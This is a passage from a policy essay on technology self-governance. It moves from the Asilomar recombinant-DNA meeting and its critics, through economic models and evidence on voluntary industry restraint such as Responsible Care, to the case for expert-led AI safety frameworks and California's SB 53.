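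Hurlbut thinks Asilomar's legacy is its approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule. As Blue and Hogan summarize his earlier work, he holds that a society should shape its technologies according to a shared idea of the public good, and that people who expect to profit should not do this alone. They also cite him among critics who say the Asilomar model leaves the public and regulators always catching up. If so, scientists are partly responsible for the pacing problem, since lawmakers wait for them to say that a technology matters. Recombinant DNA doesn't fit this argument well, because Congress was considering bills within two years of the meeting, which is fast for Congress.

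Parthasarathy's objection is more about participation. In *Governance Lessons for CRISPR/Cas9 from the Missed Opportunities of Asilomar* (2015), she judged Asilomar a poor and politically dangerous model for governing new technologies. Blue and Hogan, who quote this judgment, say she based it on the meeting's limited scope and the few opportunities for a diverse group of people to take part.

Critics most often quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Jasanoff and her coauthors quote the remark without saying when or where he made it.

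### What the defenders reply

Journalists attended the meeting, so it was not private in the ordinary sense. Tapes of the debates survive, and *Rolling Stone* published a long account. Organizers who wanted to keep the public ignorant would not have let in reporters, whose articles made recombinant DNA a national issue.

But the reporters could only describe the decision. Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls being one of just five nonscientists whom the organizers invited to participate. The press may even have strengthened the scientists' position. *Making Science Public* compares their public display of restraint to what the philosopher John Austin called a speech act, a statement that performs the act it describes. By announcing in front of witnesses that they were taking responsibility, the biologists put themselves in charge. Kennedy's complaint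 is therefore fair if "in private" means that outsiders had no say, but the scientists were not hiding.

Berg mainly defended the narrow agenda by arguing that it made agreement possible. Blue and Hogan report that he attributed the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Capron came to accept much of this. In a 2015 *New York Times* essay, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he described a consensus that the meeting had succeeded only because its organizers deliberately limited it to safety.

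The best evidence for this defense comes from some participants' attempt to widen the agenda. The working group on plasmids, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, wanted the final statement to call for an international treaty against altering microorganisms for any military purpose. The organizers left this out. When someone asked why, Baltimore said the meeting had split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about "rights of free inquiry". Berg then proposed a vaguer sentence saying that biologists should not do certain experiments with the containment then available, and almost everyone accepted it. If the participants could not agree on a sentence against germ warfare, they would probably not have agreed about eugenics or patents.

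The same episode shows that the guest list left out relevant expertise, even by the defenders' own standard of technical competence. The Biological Weapons Convention already existed, and it came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Baltimore apparently did not learn that the treaty covered new biological weapons until after Asilomar, when an official from the US arms control agency telephoned him. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, could have told the meeting about the treaty. But Cobb found no sign in Berg's papers or Meselson's that anyone had considered inviting him.

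Whether leaving a subject off the agenda does harm depends partly on who else can deal with it. Governments could deal with weapons, and in 1980 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that it covered those made with recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret program to make such weapons, and a statement from a group of biologists would almost certainly not have stopped it. Experiments on people were also partly covered by other oversight, under the federal rules on human subjects that Martin Cline broke.

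Patents were more of a gap in the agenda. Niels Reimers, Stanford's licensing manager, assured the NIH that the university would use its patent carefully to prevent misuse of the technique, but he conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' good conduct. Yi sees little evidence that patenting controlled anything in the commercial race to clone insulin, in which the UCSF team broke the NIH's rules.

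Defenders also say that Asilomar made laboratories safer. At an earlier, smaller Asilomar meeting in 1973, biologists were still discussing the danger of sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Berg later recalled calls from scientists who wanted materials for some "horror experiment" and had not thought about the hazards. By February 1978 he could cite more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no indication of harm. That record is weak evidence that the rules worked, because the feared hazards mostly did not exist. But biologists did begin to ask about hazards before starting an experiment, which was a real gain.

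### What lay people did with the question

Critics and defenders both make assumptions about what would have happened if outsiders had taken part. Cambridge offers some evidence. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory there, and the mayor, Al Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. On June 23, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held a hearing that lasted until one in the morning. According to Distillations, the scientists who came to explain the research confused the officials.

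Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board, whose members eventually included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. They visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. The city then enacted a slightly stricter version of the NIH guidelines.

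The board produced rules that laboratories could work under, and that may even have helped biotechnology companies settle nearby. Anyone who thinks the subject was too technical for the public has to explain how it did so. The board also ended up close to the biologists' position even though it owed them nothing, which is difficult for critics of Asilomar to explain.

The board probably adopted the biologists' guidelines both because they were good and because safety was the only question to which anyone had a detailed answer by 1976. In doing so, it also took over the biologists' agenda. The ordinance did not deal with human genetic engineering, although Vellucci's talk of monsters suggests that some residents were thinking about more than germs. The board's main contribution was to make the biologists persuade people who could have refused them. This took months, a real but fairly small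 loss for research that continued for decades.

The NIH's advisory committee is harder to judge because its public members joined a body that scientists already ran. Jasanoff and her coauthors say the scientific community added "a handful" of them to appease critics while Congress was threatening to legislate, and they doubt that such "token representation" affected policy. They are right about the pressure, but "a handful" understates the change. After 1978, nonscientists held about a third of the seats, and the former congressman Ray Thornton was the chair.

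It is hard to tell how much influence the new members had. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, which was what most biologists wanted. Perhaps the scientists outvoted the public members, or perhaps the same evidence convinced everyone. Jasanoff and her coauthors do not say how the public members voted, so we can't tell which. A third of the seats on an advisory committee was much less than Kennedy had proposed. His bill, which failed with the others, would have created an 11-member commission with a nonscientist majority and the power to license laboratories.

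### Berg's warning and the anniversaries

Berg became proud of Asilomar as he grew older, but he did not think the method would work everywhere. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, which Blue and Hogan quote, he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the wider public as early as possible. Once scientists from corporations "begin to dominate the research enterprise", he warned, "it will simply be too late".

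Recombinant DNA only just met this condition. Companies including Merck, General Electric and Searle had researchers at the 1975 meeting, and Boyer cofounded Genentech a year later. The field was still mostly academic, but a meeting two or three years later would have had many more participants with shares at stake.

Veterans of the first meeting had heard similar doubts in 2000, when Capron organized a 25th-anniversary conference at Asilomar. This time philosophers, historians, ethicists and government officials attended as well as scientists. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, an article for the same anniversary, noted that people generally regarded the 1975 guidelines as a success. But according to Blue and Hogan, participants in 2000 agreed that the original model was no longer appropriate. Opinion had become too polarized for consensus, and the dispute over genetically modified foods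 had shown that assurances about containment did not answer people's commercial and ethical objections. Commercial money had also given scientists conflicts of interest.

Capron applied this reasoning to gene editing in his 2015 essay. Although he credited Asilomar's success to its narrow agenda, he thought scientists should not try to repeat it, because a group dominated by them was now too self-interested and unrepresentative to take on such wide-ranging questions. Gregorowius, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp are more hopeful in *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017). They present Asilomar and a 2015 meeting on editing human embryos as lessons in how self-regulation, combined with public deliberation, can lead to regulation. In their view, the public has to be involved before a law is made.

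The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy tried to bring a wider range of people to the 50th-anniversary meeting in February 2025 than had attended the original. About 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar. Cobb, who attended, reports that they included social scientists, artists, Indigenous people, activists for and against modified organisms, and researchers from China, which had nobody at the original meeting. About a fifth were younger researchers. Even so, Kong (2025), in *On Trust*, described the participants as "our own collective bubble", and the introduction to an account by Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner who attended on a grant, called the meeting an "exclusive event".

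Participants in the wider meeting drafted nearly 30 separate statements, which they called "entreaties", instead of one shared conclusion. They published the 27 that at least a tenth of the attendees endorsed. Some, such as those on biological weapons and synthetic cells, were detailed enough to be a starting point for regulation. Others called for a different kind of economy. The participants who wrote about using genetic engineering in conservation set out both sides. This is roughly what Berg's defense would predict, that more people discussing more questions would agree on less. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose of the meeting, since nobody in 2025 was waiting for permission to restart experiments.

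The 2025 meeting also shows that a missing topic is poor evidence by itself that someone wanted to suppress it, an inference critics sometimes make about 1975. The 2025 meeting had no debate on editing human embryos or on gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population), and little on making viruses more dangerous to study them. Yet Cobb says that its organizers did not want these gaps and had explicitly highlighted the virus research. The case against the 1975 organizers is stronger because Baltimore said at the start what they would not discuss.

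### The same criticism applied to AI

Blue and Hogan criticize the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, the principles that came out of it, and the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They make three charges, some better supported than others: that the process promoted longtermism (roughly, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority), shut out the public, and entrenched industry's control over how society governs AI.

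The charge about public participation has the best evidence. The institute invited the participants, and although the conference published all its talks, the public had no chance to shape the agenda or the discussion. Blue and Hogan also name prominent critics of the AI industry who neither attended nor signed the principles or the letter, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. They do not say whether the institute invited any of these critics, and people sometimes stay away by choice, as Science for the People may have done in 1975. But the basic complaint, that the public had no say, does not depend on whether the critics were invited.

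The charge about longtermism is partly supported. Long-term concerns were on the agenda: the conference had sessions on superintelligence, the principles include a category of "long-term issues", and several speakers were well known for their interest in the far future. Blue and Hogan claim that this diverted attention from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance, but they offer no evidence that journalists or legislators paid less attention to those harms as a result. They also treat the dangers of very capable AI as distant and speculative, which was debatable in 2024 and is harder to maintain now.

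Blue and Hogan fault the biologists of 1975 for keeping to the risks they understood best, and the AI conference for concentrating on risks that nobody understood. Both could be mistakes, but the two criticisms are in some tension. This suggests that Blue and Hogan's real objection is to who set the agenda, and that they would not have been satisfied if the same people had chosen different topics.

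The charge about industry control is the weakest as it stands. Blue and Hogan write that much of the conference was about the permissibility of innovation, "ways to circumvent regulation" and the inevitability of superintelligence. Yet by the description they quote, the session on law and policy was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI, which sounds more like a request for regulation. They identify no law that the principles weakened or delayed. They concede that a pause would conflict with the technology industry's pursuit of profit, which makes the 2023 letter an odd way to serve the industry. They also cite Google's firing of Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell, which may show that ethical principles do not restrain companies but does not show that this conference gave companies control.

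Blue and Hogan's argument is stronger when they quote Berg's warning. Some of the people behind the AI conference had money or careers in the industry, whereas publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting. Companies now train the most capable AI models, so the condition that Berg set for his own method no longer holds. Anyone choosing the governors of an AI standards body would face the same problem. This conflict of interest is a reason to want a board like Cambridge's, with the power to refuse, but it doesn't prove that rules written by AI developers will be bad. The biologists had interests too, and they wrote rules that the Cambridge board could accept.

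## When voluntary restraint prevents a law

An industry with a lot of money at stake may still write rules the public can accept if it expects a law it would like even less. Economists have studied this bargain mainly in pollution, where a company can clean up voluntarily or wait until a legislature forces it to. Companies seem to restrain themselves more when a law looks likely, and voluntary programs make people less inclined to demand one. There is much less evidence that the public gets worthwhile restraint in return.

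### What the public gains by standing down

People who want a law have to learn about the problem, find each other, raise money and lobby legislators, and they may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model around this cost. Let L be the benefit of the law to the public, V the benefit of the companies' voluntary restraint, and C the cost of organizing a campaign. The public presses for the law only if

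L − V > C

The public campaigns for a law only if the benefit it would add to what the companies already do exceeds the cost of organizing. Suppose the law is worth 100 to the public, the companies' voluntary restraint is worth 70, and organizing costs 35. The law would add only 30, so the public doesn't campaign, although it would have done so without the restraint, when the law would have added 100. The restraint therefore prevents the law, even if everyone agrees that the law would be better.

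The companies deter their opponents by making them better off, whereas an established company usually deters a competitor by making its prospects worse. The public ends up with 70. Campaigning and winning would have left it with 65, from a law worth 100 minus costs of 35. The companies gain too, since they would offer restraint only if they expected it to cost them less than the law. It may well cost less, because they can choose their own methods and avoid a political fight. A voluntary rule can therefore leave everyone better off than a law would, even if the rule is weaker.

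The public's share of this gain is likely to be small, though. It would accept any restraint worth more than 65 instead of campaigning for a law, so companies that know these numbers have no reason to offer 70. If the public were harder to organize and a campaign cost 80, restraint worth a little over 20 would be enough. If a campaign cost more than 100, the companies would not need to offer anything. They can also offer less if a campaign might fail. With an even chance of success, spending 35 would buy only a 50% chance of the law's extra benefit over voluntary restraint, so restraint worth just over 30 would be enough. Small harms to millions of people are therefore likely to lead to weaker voluntary rules than large harms to one town, even if the total damage is the same, because millions of people are harder to organize.

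The argument that everyone gains also assumes that the public knows what the restraint is worth. If companies promise 70 and deliver 10, the public still stands down and ends up with 10 instead of 65. The restraint has to last as well, because companies that drop it a year later may face a public that has disbanded and would have to pay the 35 to organize. The model also treats "the public" as one group, but the people who benefit from a voluntary program may not be the people the law would have protected.

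Finally, the comparison is with a law that people have to fight for. If they could get the same law without a fight, restraint worth 70 would leave them 30 worse off.

The public can also stop pressing for a law for reasons unrelated to restraint. L may fall, as it did when the evidence about recombinant DNA became more reassuring and the case for the 1977 bills weakened. C may rise, for instance because a party hostile to the law wins the legislature. In either case, restraint has not forestalled the law in the sense that critics mean, even if the industry had a code at the time.

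### What a threat is worth to a company

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled voluntary agreements that polluters join because a legislature might otherwise pass a law. In the simplest version of this idea, the most a company will spend on restraint is the law's cost to it multiplied by the probability that the law passes.

Suppose a law would cost a chemical company $50 million and has a 60 percent chance of passing. The expected cost is $30 million, so a voluntary program that removes the threat for $20 million is worth paying for. If an election then changes the legislature and the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected cost drops to $5 million, and the program costs four times what it saves. The pollution is still just as harmful, but a company that cares only about money will drop the program, or keep it in name and stop paying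 for the expensive parts.

A program probably would not remove the threat entirely. If it only cuts the chance of a law from 60 percent to 40 percent, it is worth $10 million to the company, which would refuse to spend $20 million on it even under the stronger threat.

Real companies probably respond less sharply than this. Some restraint is hard to undo. A company that has redesigned a factory to use less solvent will not change it back, though it can easily cancel next year's inspections. Restraint also has other motives. The biologists at Asilomar feared lawsuits as well as legislation. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied a voluntary pollution program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called 33/50, found evidence that companies were also trying to get more lenient enforcement and deter boycotts. These motives can remain after a bill fails, so restraint should weaken as the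 threat of legislation fades, but not always end.

A company can also lobby to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) presents a model in which the probability of a law depends on a lobbying contest. If $4 million of lobbying cut the chance of the $50 million law from 60 percent to 10 percent, it would save $25 million in expected costs, and a company would prefer it to the $20 million program. A voluntary program can also help the lobbying, since it gives lobbyists something to show legislators.

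For this reason, early restraint is not always good for the public. Suppose a regulator plans to negotiate an agreement with an industry and can push for a bill if the talks fail. If companies have already made some cheap cuts, the bill would achieve less, so the regulator has less reason to push for it. The companies then negotiate under a weaker threat, and the public may end up with less than if the companies had done nothing until the talks began.

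Restraint can also delay a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a *Review of Economic Studies* paper that models regulators, companies and boycotts together, concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Whether the savings justify the delay depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime, which a count of laws passed would not measure.

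### Several companies facing one threat

A legislature usually threatens to regulate a whole industry, which gives each company a reason to leave the restraint to others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that restraint can still work despite this free-rider problem, because enough companies will act to keep the agreement credible even though others contribute nothing.

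For example, suppose a law would cost each of five companies $20 million and has a 60 percent chance of passing, so its expected cost to each is $12 million. The legislature will drop the bill if any three of them each adopt a $10 million program. The other two would then avoid the law without paying anything. None of the three would want to quit, because quitting would revive the bill, which would save a company $10 million but expose it to an expected cost of $12 million. But each company would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, and the bill may pass while they all wait for others to adopt the program.

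If the chance of the law falls to 40 percent, the threat's expected cost to each company is $8 million. That is less than the $10 million each contributor pays for the program, so all three contributors want to quit. The five companies together could still remove an expected cost of $40 million by spending $30 million, but none will contribute voluntarily. An industry's restraint can therefore collapse suddenly when the threat of a law weakens, even when keeping it up would still save the industry as a whole money.

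Trade associations offer a partial solution, because they can make restraint a condition of membership. But as Jennifer Nash points out, a company can often benefit from an association's lobbying without joining. She observes that environmental codes have emerged only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. In those industries a bad company harms the good ones, which gives them a reason to police it.

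### Evidence that threats produce restraint

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, since a public that is already organized can campaign more easily. Companies cut their releases more where membership grew more. This fits the model, but membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of new laws because conservation groups also organize boycotts, bring lawsuits and complain to inspectors. A company might clean up to avoid any of these.

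Political scientists call the threat of government action a "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* examined environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made them willing to regulate themselves. Once the industries had forestalled legislation, only a weak threat remained while they carried out their promises. They then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to the incentives each industry faced in its market.

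This result qualifies the calculation about fading threats. A threat may be enough to get a promise from an industry, but whether the industry keeps it after the threat has gone seems to depend on whether doing so is good for business. If customers will pay more for a cleaner product, a company has a reason to keep making it after legislators lose interest.

A credible threat of legislation does not always lead an industry even to promise to regulate itself. Niclas Meyer studied the intermodal transport industry, which moves goods by a combination of ship, rail and road. The European Commission threatened to legislate, and the industry found the threat very credible. European institutions also had considerable control over the private process. Theory predicted self-regulation under these conditions, but the threat still failed to have the desired effect. The case shows that a credible threat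 is not sufficient, though one case cannot refute the idea that threats help.

Self-governance does not always require the threat of a law. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) compares six attempts by scientists or companies to govern a risky technology. One was the campaign by the physicist Leo Szilard and others in 1939 and 1940 to withhold nuclear research that might help Germany build a bomb. No law was in prospect, but they feared the bomb, and the approach of war made other physicists take the danger seriously.

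In most of the other cases, government action or the fear of it did play a part. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States led to new laws on bioterrorism, and afterwards biology journals and companies that make synthetic DNA tried to set their own rules. The study also found that self-governance was more likely when the risks were prominent, the field was small, and journals, major customers or well-known scientists supported it. Some of these factors can reduce free-riding, as in synthetic DNA, where four companies held 80 percent of the market and large pharmaceutical companies pressed their suppliers to screen orders and customers.

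These findings are suggestive at best. A summer fellow conducted the study, starting with 20 candidate cases, spending an hour or two reviewing each, and choosing the six partly by intuition. Choosing cases where people had tried to govern themselves also makes it hard to learn why others never tried.

The study's most relevant finding is that governments usually step in later to develop and codify the rules. Its examples are better evidence that governments step in than that they codify the rules. Congress wrote restrictions on nuclear information into law after the Second World War. But the NIH made the Asilomar recommendations conditions of its grants, and the US health department responded to the DNA companies' two standards with a weaker document of its own. Only the nuclear law is codification in the strict sense. Still, government didn't simply leave the field to insiders in any of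 these cases, so people who expect self-governance to keep it out permanently will probably be disappointed.

### Evidence that restraint reduces demand for a law

Forestalling a law also requires the public, or the officials who act for it, to respond to what companies do. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using survey experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They gave participants information about voluntary environmental programs and measured whether participants still wanted the government to regulate.

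Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The result for activists is perhaps the most important because, in the terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, they pay the cost of organizing, and a law may never reach the agenda if they lose interest. One might also have expected activists to be the hardest to satisfy.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues had reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. In either case, free riders can undermine an attempt to prevent a law. If two of five companies stay out, they save money, but voters may decide that the industry still needs a law. The need for full participation could help hold an industry together, since each company would know that leaving might bring the law back. But it also lets one company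 with little to fear from the law ruin the arrangement for everyone else.

Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause and effect than any history of a failed bill. Their weakness is that they measure survey answers rather than votes. In a real legislative fight, people would also hear opponents call the program a sham, and some would remember broken promises. The experiments show that companies can reduce demand for regulation through modest self-restraint, but not how often this has determined whether a bill passed.

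The results also don't show whether the reduced demand was a mistake. If a program solves most of the problem, people are right to want less regulation. Malhotra and colleagues' subjects may have been making a sensible version of the calculation in which a law worth 100 adds only 30. Whether the public would be right to want less regulation depends on what such programs achieve.

### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

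Responsible Care, the best-studied voluntary program, is a discouraging example. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

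The program had ten guiding principles and six codes that covered more than 100 management practices. It required practices such as having a program for reducing waste, but set no limits on how much pollution companies could emit. A company could satisfy the code on pollution by redesigning a production process or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program but had never done so.

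King and Lenox wanted to know whether the program worked without penalties. They collected data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Federal law required the facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

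Companies in Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than others. They also polluted more for their size and sector, as one would expect if some joined for protection. After the program began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were fairly confident that members did not improve faster than non-members, and less confident that they improved more slowly.

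The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. A company could still have credited the program with the industry's progress since it began. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, in which case it did some good, though not in the way its members advertised.

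Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised two objections to this study. Companies chose whether to join, so members might have differed from non-members in ways that affected their pollution. The figures King and Lenox used to estimate changes in a facility's size were also unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen to 80 percent of the previous year's might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

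To deal with the first problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. The method assumes that Dow does not use what it learned at one plant to improve the other. If Dow did, the method would tend to make the program look better than it was.

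An early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In some estimates, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable plants. The final version used a larger set of plants and found that members' total toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 percent higher.

These results depend heavily on the statistical correction. In the raw figures, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. Anyone who thinks the correction went too far could therefore judge the program more favorably. But the two studies used different methods, and neither found good evidence that joining made a plant cleaner.

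The program did not require independent certification until 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on average. Serious accidents are rare, so they could have missed a modest improvement, but the result doesn't support the idea that the program lacked only certification.

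King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets safety standards for American nuclear plants and that one detailed study judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they competed less. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also backed the institute. The institute twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A government agency also backs FINRA, which disciplines American stockbrokers. The comparison suggests that self-governance works better when somebody outside the industry can punish a company for ignoring it, though the chemical and nuclear industries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this.

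King and Lenox also argue that the chemical companies were trying to protect a shared reputation. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, so they have a direct interest in a rule that works. A chemical company suffers from its own pollution mainly when other people notice it, and a trade association can help its members by changing what people notice. Companies may therefore spend their money on making restraint look valuable, because the public decides whether to campaign based on how valuable it looks.

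Responsible Care did not stop Congress from strengthening the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the program began. The act now requires chemical plants to match the pollution controls of the best plants in their category. The program may have prevented smaller laws or helped weaken this one, but the emissions studies were not designed to test this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a researcher who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that the association designed the program as publicity to stave off regulation. If that is right, Responsible Care is good evidence that the industry wanted to forestall regulation and that the program's results were disappointing, but not that it forestalled any regulation.

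### Three predictions

If companies restrain themselves to forestall laws, their promises should cluster when a law looks likely. For AI developers, one could compare the dates of their voluntary commitments with those of government hearings, bills and warnings. A match alone would not be enough, because an alarming event can separately prompt both promises and bills. The best evidence would be promises made after a law became more likely for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government, when nobody had learned anything new about the technology.

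Promises should also weaken when a law becomes less likely. Developers might withdraw a commitment, rewrite it in vaguer language or quietly miss its deadlines. The most expensive commitments should weaken first, because abandoning them saves the most money. But a developer may also drop a promise because a competitor never made it, or because the promised test turned out to be useless. The evidence would be stronger if a company kept a promise where legislators were still considering a law and abandoned the same promise elsewhere.

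The remaining prediction is that promises reduce the demand for a law among voters or legislators. Researchers can test this for voters by describing a commitment to only some of the people they survey. For legislators, they can look for members who cite the commitments as a reason to vote against a bill, especially where the vote was close. The result could differ from what Malhotra and colleagues found for pollution. People already know that pollution is harmful, so what they learn from a voluntary program is mostly that companies are dealing with it. When the technology is unfamiliar, people may first hear of the danger through a promise to guard against a disaster, and this may make them want a law more. The biologists' letter of 1974 seems to have had this effect on Congress.

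## The case that expert-led norms are faster and fit better than statute

Developers who write rules to avoid a law may still write better rules than the law would have contained. Defenders of self-governance for AI think they would, because insiders know more than regulators and can act faster. They also argue that a voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before it becomes compulsory, that statutes fix technical definitions that soon go out of date, and that American courts have weakened the agencies that might have updated those definitions. Most of these claims are at least partly true, and they make a good case for letting experts write and revise the technical details, though only a weak case for having no law.

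Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, makes the most general version of the argument. Congress is slow and divided, AI policy changes with each president, and states are passing inconsistent rules, so he expects industry self-regulation to become a primary way of governing AI in the United States in the near term. This is partly a forecast, and one could accept it without welcoming the outcome.

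He openly says that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, quotes the passage with approval, though its article also makes an unflattering comparison between his plan and a "get-out-of-jail-free card". But a self-interested motive doesn't make the premises false.

### What insiders know

To judge whether a new model is dangerous, a regulator needs information that is mostly secret or exists only as know-how among the developer's staff. Lawfare adds that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret that information if the regulator had it.

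A state can hire experts, but it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on California's AI law, lists where its contributors have since gone to work. One moved to the state office that receives reports of AI accidents and another to Anthropic, while one of the report's advisers moved to OpenAI.

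The bigger weakness in the premise is that developers partly control what outsiders know. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. Anthropic itself introduces its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by remarking that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs.

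Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable, and people who worry about a race between developers might agree with it, but it justifies keeping information from competitors, not from a government that can keep it confidential. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The state must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the public-records law. Senator Kennedy's 1977 bill on recombinant DNA had no such protection, which is partly why it alarmed people who dealt with patents. A company will probably tell a regulator in confidence some things it would never publish, so a law can narrow the information gap in a way that voluntary openness cannot. However, the developers write the summaries, so they still choose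 much of what the state learns.

### How long rules take

Hemphill and Longstreet's *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* repeats the usual claim that people can adopt and revise soft law much faster than formal regulation. The dates support this, but less clearly than one might expect.

| Rule | Starting point | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' interim rules | Letter, July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months |
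| NIH guidelines | Letter, July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 months |
| Cambridge ordinance | Hearing, June 1976 | February 1977 | 8 months |
| British regulations on genetic manipulation | Letter, July 1974 | August 1978 | 49 months |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | Promise in Seoul, May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

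Britain was very slow, but the Cambridge city council took about as long as the biologists, even though it started out knowing nothing about the subject. For AI, the gap between the voluntary frameworks and the California law was three months. In these frameworks, developers explain how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Companies promised them to governments at a summit in Seoul. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the next summit, in Paris, lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the companies that had just issued theirs.

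These figures depend on when one starts counting. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, so the practice took about 17 months to reach the companies on Wildeford's list. SB 53 was in a sense the second attempt at a California law. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California took 23 months if one counts from that bill. But SB 53 began as a much smaller measure. Wiener added the requirements for large developers only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. California could move that fast partly because the companies had already written frameworks it could copy.

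The premise is stronger when applied to a single company revising its own policy, which it can do on the day it decides to. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks because it was worried about AI that improves itself. No legislature could have ordered that delay in time. But Anthropic could also have cancelled the delay a week later, and no other developer had to join in.

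### Rules that loosen as easily as they tighten

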